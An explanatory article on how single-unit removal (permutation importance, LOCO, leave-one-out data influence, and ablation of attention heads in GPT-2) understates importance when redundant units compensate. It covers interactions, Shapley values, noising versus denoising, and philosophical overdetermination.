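# Why removing one unit at a time understates importance when others compensate

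## Removing one unit to measure its importance

A common way to measure how much one part of a machine learning model matters is to remove it and see how much worse the model gets. Researchers do this with the input features that a model reads (such as a patient's age), the examples it learned from, and the components inside it that do the computing. A *unit* is whichever of these they remove. If the model's error rises sharply, they call the unit important. If the error barely changes, they call it unimportant, but this second inference is shaky because another unit may carry the same information, or its output may change in a way that makes up for the loss. Two units can then each look unimportant even though removing both makes the model perform much worse.

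Work on features, examples and components developed in separate fields, which gave similar procedures different names. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) helped organize the work on features by treating many ways of disturbing an input as simulated removals. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argued more broadly that the three fields share one problem and one set of techniques. They also noted that removing features or training examples one at a time misses how they interact.

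### Refitting the model or freezing it

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house from its floor area, number of rooms and ten other features. To remove floor area, an analyst can delete that column from the data, train a new model on the rest, and compare the two models' errors. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the trained model and shuffle the floor-area column, so that each house gets another house's area. Both methods count as removing the feature, but they can give very different estimates of its importance.

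Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring feature importance, write each procedure as a difference in expected loss. Shuffling gives permutation feature importance:

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, \hat f(X))\right]$$

Refitting gives LOCO, short for "leave one covariate out":

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, \hat f(X))\right]$$

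Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $L$ the loss, $X_j$ the feature in question, $\tilde X_j$ its shuffled version and $X_{-j}$ all the other features. The first formula evaluates one model, $\hat f$, twice. The second uses two models, because $\hat f_{-j}$ is retrained without feature $j$.

A frozen model that relies heavily on floor area will predict badly when that column is scrambled, even if the number of rooms would have served almost as well. LOCO refits the model without floor area, so the model learns to use the number of rooms instead. LOCO therefore measures only what floor area adds to the other features, which may be very little even if the original model relied on it heavily. Both measurements are correct, but people often confuse them.

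Each procedure also has its own fault. Shuffling produces houses that could not exist, such as one with a single room of 300 square metres, and Burk and colleagues warn that such implausible combinations can make the scores misleading. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) objects that refitting yields an entirely different model, so the comparison may not be fair. When features depend on one another, the same paper advises leaving them out as a group.

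A training example acts on a model only during training, so the exact way to remove it is to train again without it. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces this *leave-one-out* method back to work by Cook and Weisberg in 1982. It defines the influence of an example as the loss on some test case after training without it, minus the loss after training with it. Scoring a dataset of $n$ examples takes $n+1$ training runs if training is deterministic. For modern networks it mostly isn't, and two runs on identical data can differ on a test case by more than deleting one example would change the result. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this error, but halving it takes about four times as many runs. Even a perfect measurement would be incomplete. *Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that deleting an example suppresses only the information unique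 to it, while the information it shares with other examples stays in the training set.

When researchers remove an internal component of a language model, they nearly always keep the remaining weights fixed. Retraining a large network once per component would take far too much compute, and it wouldn't show how the original network works. The choice affects how the measurement can go wrong, because retraining can build new substitutes for the removed component from any remaining information, while a frozen network has only the substitutes it formed during its original training.

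### How a transformer adds up its answer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a *logit*; a higher logit means a higher probability. The models discussed here are transformers, which consist of layers with two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, which are small neural networks) process each position separately.

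Both kinds write to the same place. At each position the model keeps a long vector, the *residual stream*, which starts out as a numerical code for the token at that position. Every head and every MLP layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so the final state is a plain sum. A normalization step then divides the sum by a measure of its own size, and a fixed matrix converts the result into logits:

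$$\text{logits} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(e + \sum_{l}(a_l + m_l)\Big)W$$

where $e$ is the starting code, $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP in layer $l$, $\sigma$ is the size of the sum, and $W$ is the matrix. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, make use of a handy property of this arrangement: as long as $\sigma$ stays put, each logit splits into separate contributions, one per component. In practice $\sigma$ does not stay put, because taking away one component changes the sum and so changes the scale of all the rest.

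Much of the research on removing components uses one small task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, sentences like this one:

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence, so the task is called *indirect object identification*, or IOI. Wang and colleagues score the model by subtracting the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". This *logit difference* is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, such as the model's general tendency to predict a name next. Over 100,000 such prompts it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

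That last figure is based on a lenient scoring rule. It counts a prompt as solved when "Mary" scores higher than "John", even if a third word beats them both, and the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task to study the model's mistakes, reports an accuracy of 79.7%; a stricter scoring rule would explain most of the gap. The logit difference is still a good measure for ablation work because it changes gradually, whereas accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong.

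### What to put in a component's place

*Ablation* means replacing a unit's output with a stand-in value while the rest of the model runs as before. A head's output is one term in a sum, so removing the head from a frozen network requires some other value for that term. Three kinds of stand-in value are common.

*Zero ablation*, the simplest option, sets the unit's output to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses it for its main experiments, but notes that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and repeats the work with averages as a check. If a head always adds roughly the same vector, whatever the text, later components may have come to depend on that constant. Setting the head's output to zero then removes the constant along with the information, so some of the damage is unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and suspected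 this was the reason.

*Mean ablation* replaces the unit's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. The average keeps what is constant across those prompts and loses what varies, so the choice of prompts determines what information is removed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the same point about resampling. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar as the IOI sentences but with three unrelated names. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated. With their reference sentences, an ablated head still indicates that the sentence ends with a name, but not which name.

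*Resample ablation* replaces a unit's output with its output on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pasting in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but preserves the information that the text is in English and about a location. Shuffling a column of house data similarly replaces an input feature's values with values from other houses. Because a single replacement can be unrepresentative, McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation, but still described the individual results as noisy.

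*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines a more elaborate variant, which replaces the component with the constant that reduces the model's performance the least. This guards against blaming a component for damage done by a badly chosen replacement. However, none of these replacements stops the rest of the network from behaving differently once the component is gone.

### Direct effect, total effect and a worked example

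A head can help a model towards "Mary" by adding to the logit of "Mary" itself, or by supplying information that later heads and MLP layers use. McGrath and colleagues separate the two with definitions from the study of causation. The *total effect* of ablating a unit is the whole change in the output, with every later unit free to recompute. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when all other units keep the values they had in the intact run. In symbols, for a unit $Z$ moved from $z$ to $z'$ on an input $u$, with $Y$ the output and $M$ all the other units:

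$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(u \mid Z = z') - Y(u \mid Z = z)$$

$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(u \mid Z = z',\, M = m(u)) - Y(u \mid Z = z)$$

Here $m(u)$ stands for the values the other units took before the intervention. In a transformer, the direct effect takes little compute because it follows from the component's own term in the sum, with $\sigma$ held at its original value.

A toy model with two units shows how much the two effects can differ. Unit A adds $a = 2.0$ to the output. Unit B reads $a$ and adds $1.9 - 0.7a$, which is 0.5 in the intact model, so the output is 2.5. Ablation here sets a unit's contribution to zero.

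| Condition | A writes | B writes | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| A removed, B held at its old value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| A removed, B free to change | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| B removed | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

A supplies four fifths of the output, yet removing it lowers the output by only 0.6, slightly more than removing B does. Adding the two individual losses gives a predicted loss of 1.1 from removing both, but the actual loss is 2.5. The difference of 1.4 is the *interaction*, the part of a joint effect that the single effects do not account for. It equals the amount by which B's output rose when A was removed.

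Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure *self-repair* the same way, by subtracting the change in the ablated head's direct effect from the actual change in the logit. For unit A that is $-0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4$, so B compensated for 70% of the loss. This proportion is realistic, since McGrath and colleagues estimated about 70% for the middle layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model. They named this response the Hydra effect.

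B's formula fits two descriptions. Either B has something in reserve and supplies it when A is missing, or B cancels 70% of whatever A writes in the intact model and has nothing to cancel once A is gone. Both descriptions give the same table, so we cannot tell from ablation results alone which one is correct.

In *passive redundancy*, unlike self-repair, a copy was there all along and no other unit's output has to change. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is an OR gate. Suppose units A and B each send a signal to a third unit, C, which writes 2.0 to the output if at least one signal arrives. Removing A alone changes neither B's signal nor the output, and the same holds for removing B, but removing both lowers the output by 2.0. Comparing A's direct and total effects doesn't reveal this redundancy, because both are zero. A writes only to C, so it has no direct effect on the output, and C still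 receives B's signal when A is removed. Restoring one signal in a run where both are missing does reveal it, because either signal alone restores the full output.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads, which matter little until other heads are removed, as OR gates too. This analogy is accurate enough to predict the result of a single ablation, but it doesn't show whether any other unit's output changed. A researcher can check by recording the other units before and after the ablation. In the table, B rises from 0.5 to 1.9, while in the OR gate it stays the same.

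A copy does not always hide a unit's importance. If A and B both added 2.0 directly to the sum, removing A from the frozen model would still lower the sum by 2.0. A passive copy masks the loss only if a later unit produces the same output from one signal as from two, or if someone refits the model so that it relies more on the copy.

When an input feature is removed, a correlated feature usually compensates, because a refitted model can use it instead. When a training example is removed, a duplicate or near-duplicate usually remains in the training set. Removing a head or layer leaves the other weights unchanged, but a small drop in performance can mean that another component's output shifted or that a later component needed only one of two signals.

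## What algebra shows about removing one redundant unit

We can calculate the effect of every removal exactly in a model small enough to write on one line, so any gap between the single effects and the joint effect comes from the model and not from noisy measurement. The smallest such model is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one of its inputs, A and B, is on. When both are on, removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

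A third input makes the units' importance even harder to detect. When A, B and C are all on, removing any one or two of them causes no loss, but removing all three causes a loss of 1. An experimenter who tested every unit and every pair would still conclude that none of the three matters.

The spare input of an OR gate is a perfect substitute for the other. Correlated features and repeated training examples usually replace each other only in part, so removing one has a small but nonzero effect.

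### Two correlated features

Suppose an outcome depends equally on two features:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + \varepsilon$$

Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation $\rho$ is 0.9, and $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to either. Assume also that the features have a straight-line relationship and that the model has enough data to learn the true coefficients, which are both 1.

Now delete $x_1$ and refit. The best guess at $x_1$ from $x_2$ is $0.9x_2$, so the refitted model predicts $1.9x_2$, and most of the lost information comes back through the larger coefficient. The part that doesn't come back is $x_1 - 0.9x_2$, which has variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. With squared error as the loss and $\beta$ as the feature's coefficient, this gives

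$$\mathrm{LOCO}_1 = \beta^2(1-\rho^2) = 0.19$$

and the same for $x_2$. Deleting both features costs the whole variance of $x_1 + x_2$, which is $1 + 1 + 2(0.9) = 3.8$. That is 20 times either single effect and 10 times their sum.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show that in linear models generally, LOCO equals a feature's squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. If another feature predicts $x_1$ perfectly, LOCO is 0 however large $\beta$ is. They warn that a reader could easily take this to mean that the outcome doesn't depend on $x_1$. In the linear model, dividing LOCO by the unpredictable variance recovers $\beta^2$. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, earlier proposed calculating what LOCO would be if the features were independent, which is harder to estimate.

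If the model is frozen with both coefficients at 1, replacing $x_1$ with its mean, 0, raises the squared error by 1. This is about five times the LOCO value, because the coefficient on $x_2$ can't adjust to compensate. But the two single effects still add up to only 2, while removing both features raises the error by 3.8. The gap arises because the errors from the two missing features usually have the same sign, and squaring their sum adds $2x_1x_2$, which averages 1.8. So removing one feature at a time can understate joint importance even when the rest of the model doesn't change in response.

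A negative correlation reverses this effect. If $\rho$ is $-0.9$, LOCO is still 0.19 for each feature, but deleting both raises the loss by only 0.2, about half the sum of the single effects. The two features nearly cancel in $y$, so each is of little use without the other. In this example, with equal coefficients, single removals understate the joint effect only when the correlation is positive.

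### Two copies of a training example

For training examples, take a model that predicts $y$ as $wx$ and has seen $k$ copies of a single point, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. Ridge regression chooses the coefficient $w$ that fits the data while paying a penalty for being large. With a penalty of 0.1, it minimises

$$k(1-w)^2 + 0.1w^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w = \frac{k}{k+0.1}$$

The coefficient $w$ is 0.952 with two copies, 0.909 with one, and 0 with none. Removing one copy lowers $w$ by 0.043, and removing both lowers it by 0.952, about 22 times as much. If the penalty were zero, $w$ would be 1 with one or more copies, and the two copies would form an exact OR gate.

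Retraining without each example in turn takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use a first-order influence estimate instead. They calculate how quickly $w$ changes as the weight on one example falls slightly below 1, and extrapolate that rate to a weight of 0. Here the rate is $0.1/(k+0.1)^2$, or 0.023 for two copies, about half the true effect of removing one. Doubling it to estimate the effect of removing both gives 0.045, about a twentieth of the true effect. Both estimates are too low because $w$ rises steeply with the first copy and then levels off, and the slope at two copies reflects only the level part.

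As the number of copies grows, the first-order estimate becomes more accurate for removing one copy but less accurate for removing all of them. With ten copies, the estimate for removing one is 0.00098 and the true effect is 0.00109, an error of 10%. For removing all ten, the estimate is 0.0098 and the true effect is 0.99. Good agreement with retraining runs that each leave out one example is therefore no evidence that a first-order method works on groups. Methods for group influence have to account for how the effect of removing a copy grows as fewer copies remain.

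Classifiers can show the same effect without any approximation. *Absolute Shapley Value* (Liu, 2020) gives the example of a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a boundary. If a point has an exact copy in the data, its leave-one-out value is zero or very low, however important the point is. Nearby points can have the same effect as exact copies. In a toy dataset of several clusters, *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) finds a nonzero leave-one-out value for only one point, the single member of its cluster. Removing any other point leaves a neighbour in place, so the boundary doesn't move. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves the general case for data that falls into groups of interchangeable members. If every group has at least two members, every example has a leave-one-out value of exactly 0, so a ranking by that value is arbitrary.

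### Removing a unit and adding it

Instead of removing one copy from two, we could add one copy to an empty training set, which moves the coefficient from 0 to 0.909. Counting that effect once for each copy gives 1.818, nearly twice the 0.952 that the two copies achieve together, whereas the effects of the two single removals sum to 0.087. The table makes the same comparison for the other examples, including an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are on.

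| Case | Remove one | Sum of single removals | Remove both | Add one to nothing | Sum of single additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two features, refitted | 0.19 | 0.38 | 3.8 | 3.61 | 7.22 |
| Two features, frozen | 1 | 2 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Two training copies | 0.043 | 0.087 | 0.952 | 0.909 | 1.818 |
| AND gate | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first four rows, each unit adds less when the other is already present, so the summed effects of single removals understate the joint effect and those of single additions overstate it. In the AND gate, each input is useless without the other, so removals overstate the joint effect and additions understate it. With two units, the two errors are always equal in size. For the refitted features, the joint effect is 3.8, while the removals sum to 0.38 and the additions to 7.22, so each sum is off by 3.42.

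Researchers who study language models can also run the test in either direction. *Noising*, or resample ablation, removes information by pasting one component's output from an altered prompt into a run on the normal prompt. *Denoising* does the reverse, adding information by pasting one component's output from the normal prompt into a run on the altered prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Noising one input at a time misses both inputs of an OR gate, and denoising one at a time misses both inputs of an AND gate.

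### Dividing a joint effect among its units

Let $L(S)$ be the loss from removing a set of units $S$. We can always write it as the sum of the single losses plus an interaction for every subset of two or more units:

$$L(S) = \sum_{i \in S} L(\{i\}) + \sum_{\substack{T \subseteq S \\ |T| \ge 2}} I(T), \qquad I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|} L(R)$$

For two units, $I$ is the joint loss minus the two single losses. It is 1 for the OR gate, 3.42 for the refitted features, 0.866 for the training copies and $-1$ for the AND gate. For three units, $I$ is the joint loss minus the three pair losses, plus the three single losses. The three-input OR gate has no pair interactions, so its entire joint loss of 1 is a three-way interaction.

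*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves this decomposition for the components of a transformer, though the algebra works for any units. The decomposition is exact but has far too many terms to compute in full. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets in all.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, condenses all of this to one number per unit. Imagine removing all $n$ units one after another, in a random order, and noting how much extra loss each removal causes. A unit's Shapley value is its average extra loss over every possible order $\pi$:

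$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[L(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - L(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in that order. The OR gate has two orders. If A goes first, its removal costs 0, and if it goes second, its removal costs 1, so its value is ½, and so is B's. The values always add up to the loss from removing everything, because each interaction is split equally among the units in it.

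*Data Shapley* (2019) proposed replacing leave-one-out values of training data with the Shapley value, for fairness. One of its conditions is that two examples that contribute equally to every subset get equal values. Leave-one-out meets that condition on the OR gate, since it gives both inputs 0. It falls short because these values don't add up to the joint effect of 1.

Equal splitting makes copies dilute one another's value. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that duplicating an entire dataset halves the total value of the original examples, if the duplicates leave the trained model unchanged. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* shows that in a group of $m$ interchangeable examples, only the first to arrive adds anything, and each is equally likely to be first, so each gets $1/m$ of the group's worth. Someone who discards the lowest-valued examples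 first might therefore start by deleting the entire largest group, even though keeping one member would have preserved the group's whole contribution.

Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that the Shapley value solves the problem of correlated features. If $x_1$ is an exact copy of $x_2$ and the outcome depends only on $x_2$, the Shapley value still gives half the credit to $x_1$. This even split is reasonable for a question about prediction, since no amount of data could reveal which of two identical columns the outcome depends on, but it is a poor answer to a question about causes. Verdinelli and Wasserman also ask why a feature's importance should depend on how it performs in every possible submodel, when most of those models predict badly. A LOCO value is at least easy to interpret, because it is the rise in prediction error when the feature is removed.

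Each input has a Shapley value of ½ in both the OR gate and the AND gate, even though either input is enough in the OR gate and both are needed in the AND gate. Averaging over orders gives values that add up to the total effect, but it hides whether the units are substitutes. Reporting the single effects and the interaction separately shows whether they are.

### Noising and denoising in a transformer

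Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the distinction between removing and adding to attention heads. Their method compares four runs of the model, with $a$ as the normal prompt, $a'$ as the altered prompt, $M$ as the output of the head and $Y$ as the final score:

| | Rest of the model runs on $a$ | Rest of the model runs on $a'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Head's output from $a$ | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a', M(a))$ |
| Head's output from $a'$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ | $Y(a')$ |

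Noising measures the drop from top to bottom in the left column, which they call the *natural indirect effect*, or NIE. Denoising measures the same drop in the right column, the *pure indirect effect*, or PIE. "Indirect" here refers to the route from the prompt through the head to the output. Apart from its sign, the NIE is the total effect of ablating the head, as defined earlier. The gap between the columns is their interaction term:

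$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathrm{PIE} + \mathrm{INT}, \qquad \mathrm{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

For an input to the OR gate, the NIE is 0 and the PIE is 1. INT is the effect of removal (the NIE) minus the effect of addition (the PIE), so redundancy makes it negative, in this case $-1$. The interaction $I$ in the decomposition is positive for the same gate because it is the effect of joint removal minus the effects of the single removals. With only two units, INT and $I$ are equal in size and opposite in sign.

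INT depends on how the output curves. The NIE and the PIE both measure the change in the score when the head's output shifts by an amount $\delta_M$. They start from different places, separated by $\delta_B$, the change in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the head. If the score were a straight-line function of the residual stream, the starting place wouldn't matter and INT would be zero. Otherwise

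$$\mathrm{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B, \qquad |\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

where $\Psi$ is the function that turns the residual stream into the score, $\nabla^2\Psi$ is its matrix of second derivatives, and $\bar H$ is the average of that matrix over the region between the four runs. The frozen regression follows the same formula. The second derivative of squared error is 2, the two shifts are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $2x_1x_2$ averages 1.8.

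The bound implies that when the two prompts are similar, INT should be small, and NIE and PIE should rank heads similarly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this with rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the altered prompt changes one word from singular to plural or back. For the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the three-name version gave 0.15. The lowest correlation was 0.10, for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year.

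Choosing very similar prompts therefore makes the two rankings agree, but both can then miss components. When the researchers swapped the names, all four heads they class as induction heads dropped out of the top 26 by NIE. One of these heads ranks second when the altered prompt has three unrelated names instead. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so it cannot be used to find heads that detect the repetition.

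Tests on synthetic models can also miss the problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from hand-written algorithms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these models and found that INT was essentially zero throughout 99 of them. A method could do well on those 99 without being tested on a substantial interaction.

### Heads that each ranking misses

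The IOI task is useful for comparing the two measures because Wang and colleagues had already identified a *circuit* of 26 heads that perform it and worked out what they do. Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads use this to steer the *name movers* away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Negative name movers push towards the wrong name. The table shows some of Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results, averaged over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with each head's rank among all 144 in brackets. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

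| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
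| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |

Noising makes the name movers look far less important than denoising does. L9H9 adds 2.575 to the logit difference when it is the only head with its normal output pasted in, but removing it from a normal run lowers the difference by only 0.294. Removing L9H6 improves the score. The four backup heads that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE and between 15th and 128th by NIE. Keeping only the top 26 heads by NIE would drop one of these four backups and one of the three main name movers.

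Ranking by PIE causes different mistakes. It leaves out eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name, and the ninth, L5H5, ranks only 19th. NIE places all nine in the top 26. The altered prompt contains no repeated name, so when a researcher pastes in one detector's normal output, the heads that work with it have nothing to combine it with. Denoising also favours late components in general. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, a component's output on the normal prompt already reflects what every earlier component computed there, so pasting in a late head's output also brings in earlier heads' results.

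INT combines a head's interactions with the entire rest of the model, so a negative value does not show which other heads overlap with it. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers have a negative INT, but their effect is about the same whether or not the researchers first ablate the name movers. L10H2, whose INT is close to zero, behaves like a backup: its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers are ablated. L11H2 goes from lowering the score by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. These results weaken the paper's suggestion that negative INT explains why noising misses backup heads. Some of the mismatch may come from the original labels, because Wang and colleagues chose backup heads by their effect after ablating the name movers, without requiring that the effect had grown.

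Measuring pairs gives more specific information and sometimes reveals an overlap. On the Greater-Than task, ablating the layer 1 MLP lowers the score by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, so the interaction is 0.216, about a fifth of the joint effect. But a positive interaction doesn't always mean redundancy. On the IOI task, removing L8H6 lowers the score by 1.21, and removing the negative name mover L10H7 raises it by 1.25. These effects would roughly cancel if they were additive, but the interaction is 0.63, so removing both heads lowers the score by about 0.6. The heads don't substitute for each other. L10H7 does about half its harm only when L8H6 is working, so removing L10H7 helps less once L8H6 is gone.

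Removing a larger group of units can do less damage than removing a smaller group within it. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The smaller ablation did more damage on 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but once the circuit is gone they push the model towards the wrong name, and removing them as well recovers about 1.08. The joint effect of a group therefore also depends on what remains in the model.

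These results are averages from one well-studied circuit. For 22 of its 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the mean. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that INT is easy to interpret here because the heads fall into distinct groups, which may not be true of other tasks and models.

### Overdetermined causes

David Lewis based his 1973 theory of causation on *counterfactual dependence*, where an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. Removing one unit tests for this dependence, and the test fails when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same time. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by this test neither throw broke it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and it has the structure of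 an OR gate.

If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can hit it, this is a case of *preemption*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates preemption with two assassins, one of whom holds his fire when he sees the other shoot. Lewis dealt with this case by following the chain of events. The victim's death depends on the bullet in flight, because by then the second assassin has already decided not to shoot, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Lewis thought cases of symmetrical overdetermination were unsuitable for testing a theory because people have no clear judgement about them.

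Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that researchers can't ignore these cases because neural networks contain so many redundant parts. He classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and expects ablation to find the main head but miss its backup, which shows up only after the main head is gone. But ablation finds the main head only because compensation is usually incomplete. If the backup were perfect, ablation would miss the main head too, just as the bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw. Overdetermination is harder to detect, because researchers can't tell from any single ablation where to start looking.

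Ablating one component at a time keeps the search manageable but misses some components. Mueller argues that these omissions won't be random if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, because single ablations will systematically miss those kinds. He also considers the objection that components in a network have degrees of influence, whereas a rock either breaks a bottle or doesn't. But researchers still tend to keep only the components whose effect passes some threshold, so they treat small effects as if they were zero.

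Later theories handle redundant causes by changing other conditions before testing whether the outcome depends on the cause. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, consider a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single vote changed the result, but if five of the other voters had switched sides, each remaining vote would have been decisive. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of changes that makes the outcome depend on it. Each voter's responsibility is therefore 1/6, and each OR gate input's is 1/2. Unlike Shapley values, these figures need not add up to 1.

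When Suzy's rock arrives first, their definition also gives her a responsibility of ½ and Billy 0, because his rock never hit the bottle. The Shapley value would give each of them ½, because removing her throw has the same effect as removing his, whether or not the other throw is also removed. To tell preemption from overdetermination, we need to know what happened between the throws and the bottle breaking, just as a researcher needs recordings of the other units to tell self-repair from passive redundancy.

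The same problem arises in law when several people each do enough to cause a harm. *Degrees of Causation*, by Braham and van Hees, starts from a legal test that counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each input of the OR gate passes this test because it is sufficient by itself. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, by Ferey and Dehez, uses the Shapley value to divide the causal contribution among the wrongdoers.

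It is uncertain how often language models contain true overdetermination. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large model. He noted that when several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own. The two MLPs in the Greater-Than task follow this pattern, since each has a clear effect alone and only a fifth of their joint effect comes from interaction between them.

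For the redundancy that does exist, Mueller recommends ablating a component when it is active, injecting its activity when it is inactive, and keeping it if either test changes the output. This finds every input of an OR gate or an AND gate, but it misses the inputs of a majority vote. In a vote among three units, the output is 1 if at least two are on. When all three are on, removing one leaves the output at 1. When all three are off, turning one on leaves the output at 0. Every unit therefore has an NIE, a PIE and an INT of 0, even though removing any two of the three active units drops the output to 0.

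## Simulations with correlated input features

The algebra above assumes a known model and unlimited data. An analyst usually has a few thousand rows and a learned model, often a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Real data also don't show how important each feature truly is. In a simulation, the experimenter knows this because they write the equation that generates the outcome. They also choose how strongly the features correlate, so they can change only the correlation and attribute any resulting change in an importance score to it.

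### Shuffling a feature in a frozen forest

In *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024) simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus noise. In their first scenario, features 1 to 5 have a coefficient of 1, feature 6 has a coefficient of 0, and the other four have coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5. Only features 1 and 2 are correlated, so feature 3 serves as a control. For each level of correlation, they generated 1,000 datasets and compared the average rank each method gave each feature.

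With no correlation, all the methods gave similar ranks. As the correlation rose, permutation importance in a random forest ranked features 1 and 2 too high, whereas LOCO scores fall as correlation rises. The second scenario sets the coefficient of feature 1 to 0, so that it has no effect on the outcome, but keeps its correlation with feature 2. At correlations of 0.5 and above, permutation importance in the forest still ranked feature 1 too high and feature 2 slightly too low.

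A likely reason is that trees can split on feature 1 in place of feature 2 when the two carry nearly the same information. The forest's predictions then depend on both, and shuffling either one makes them worse. The high score for feature 1 may accurately describe this forest, but it is misleading about how the outcome arises.

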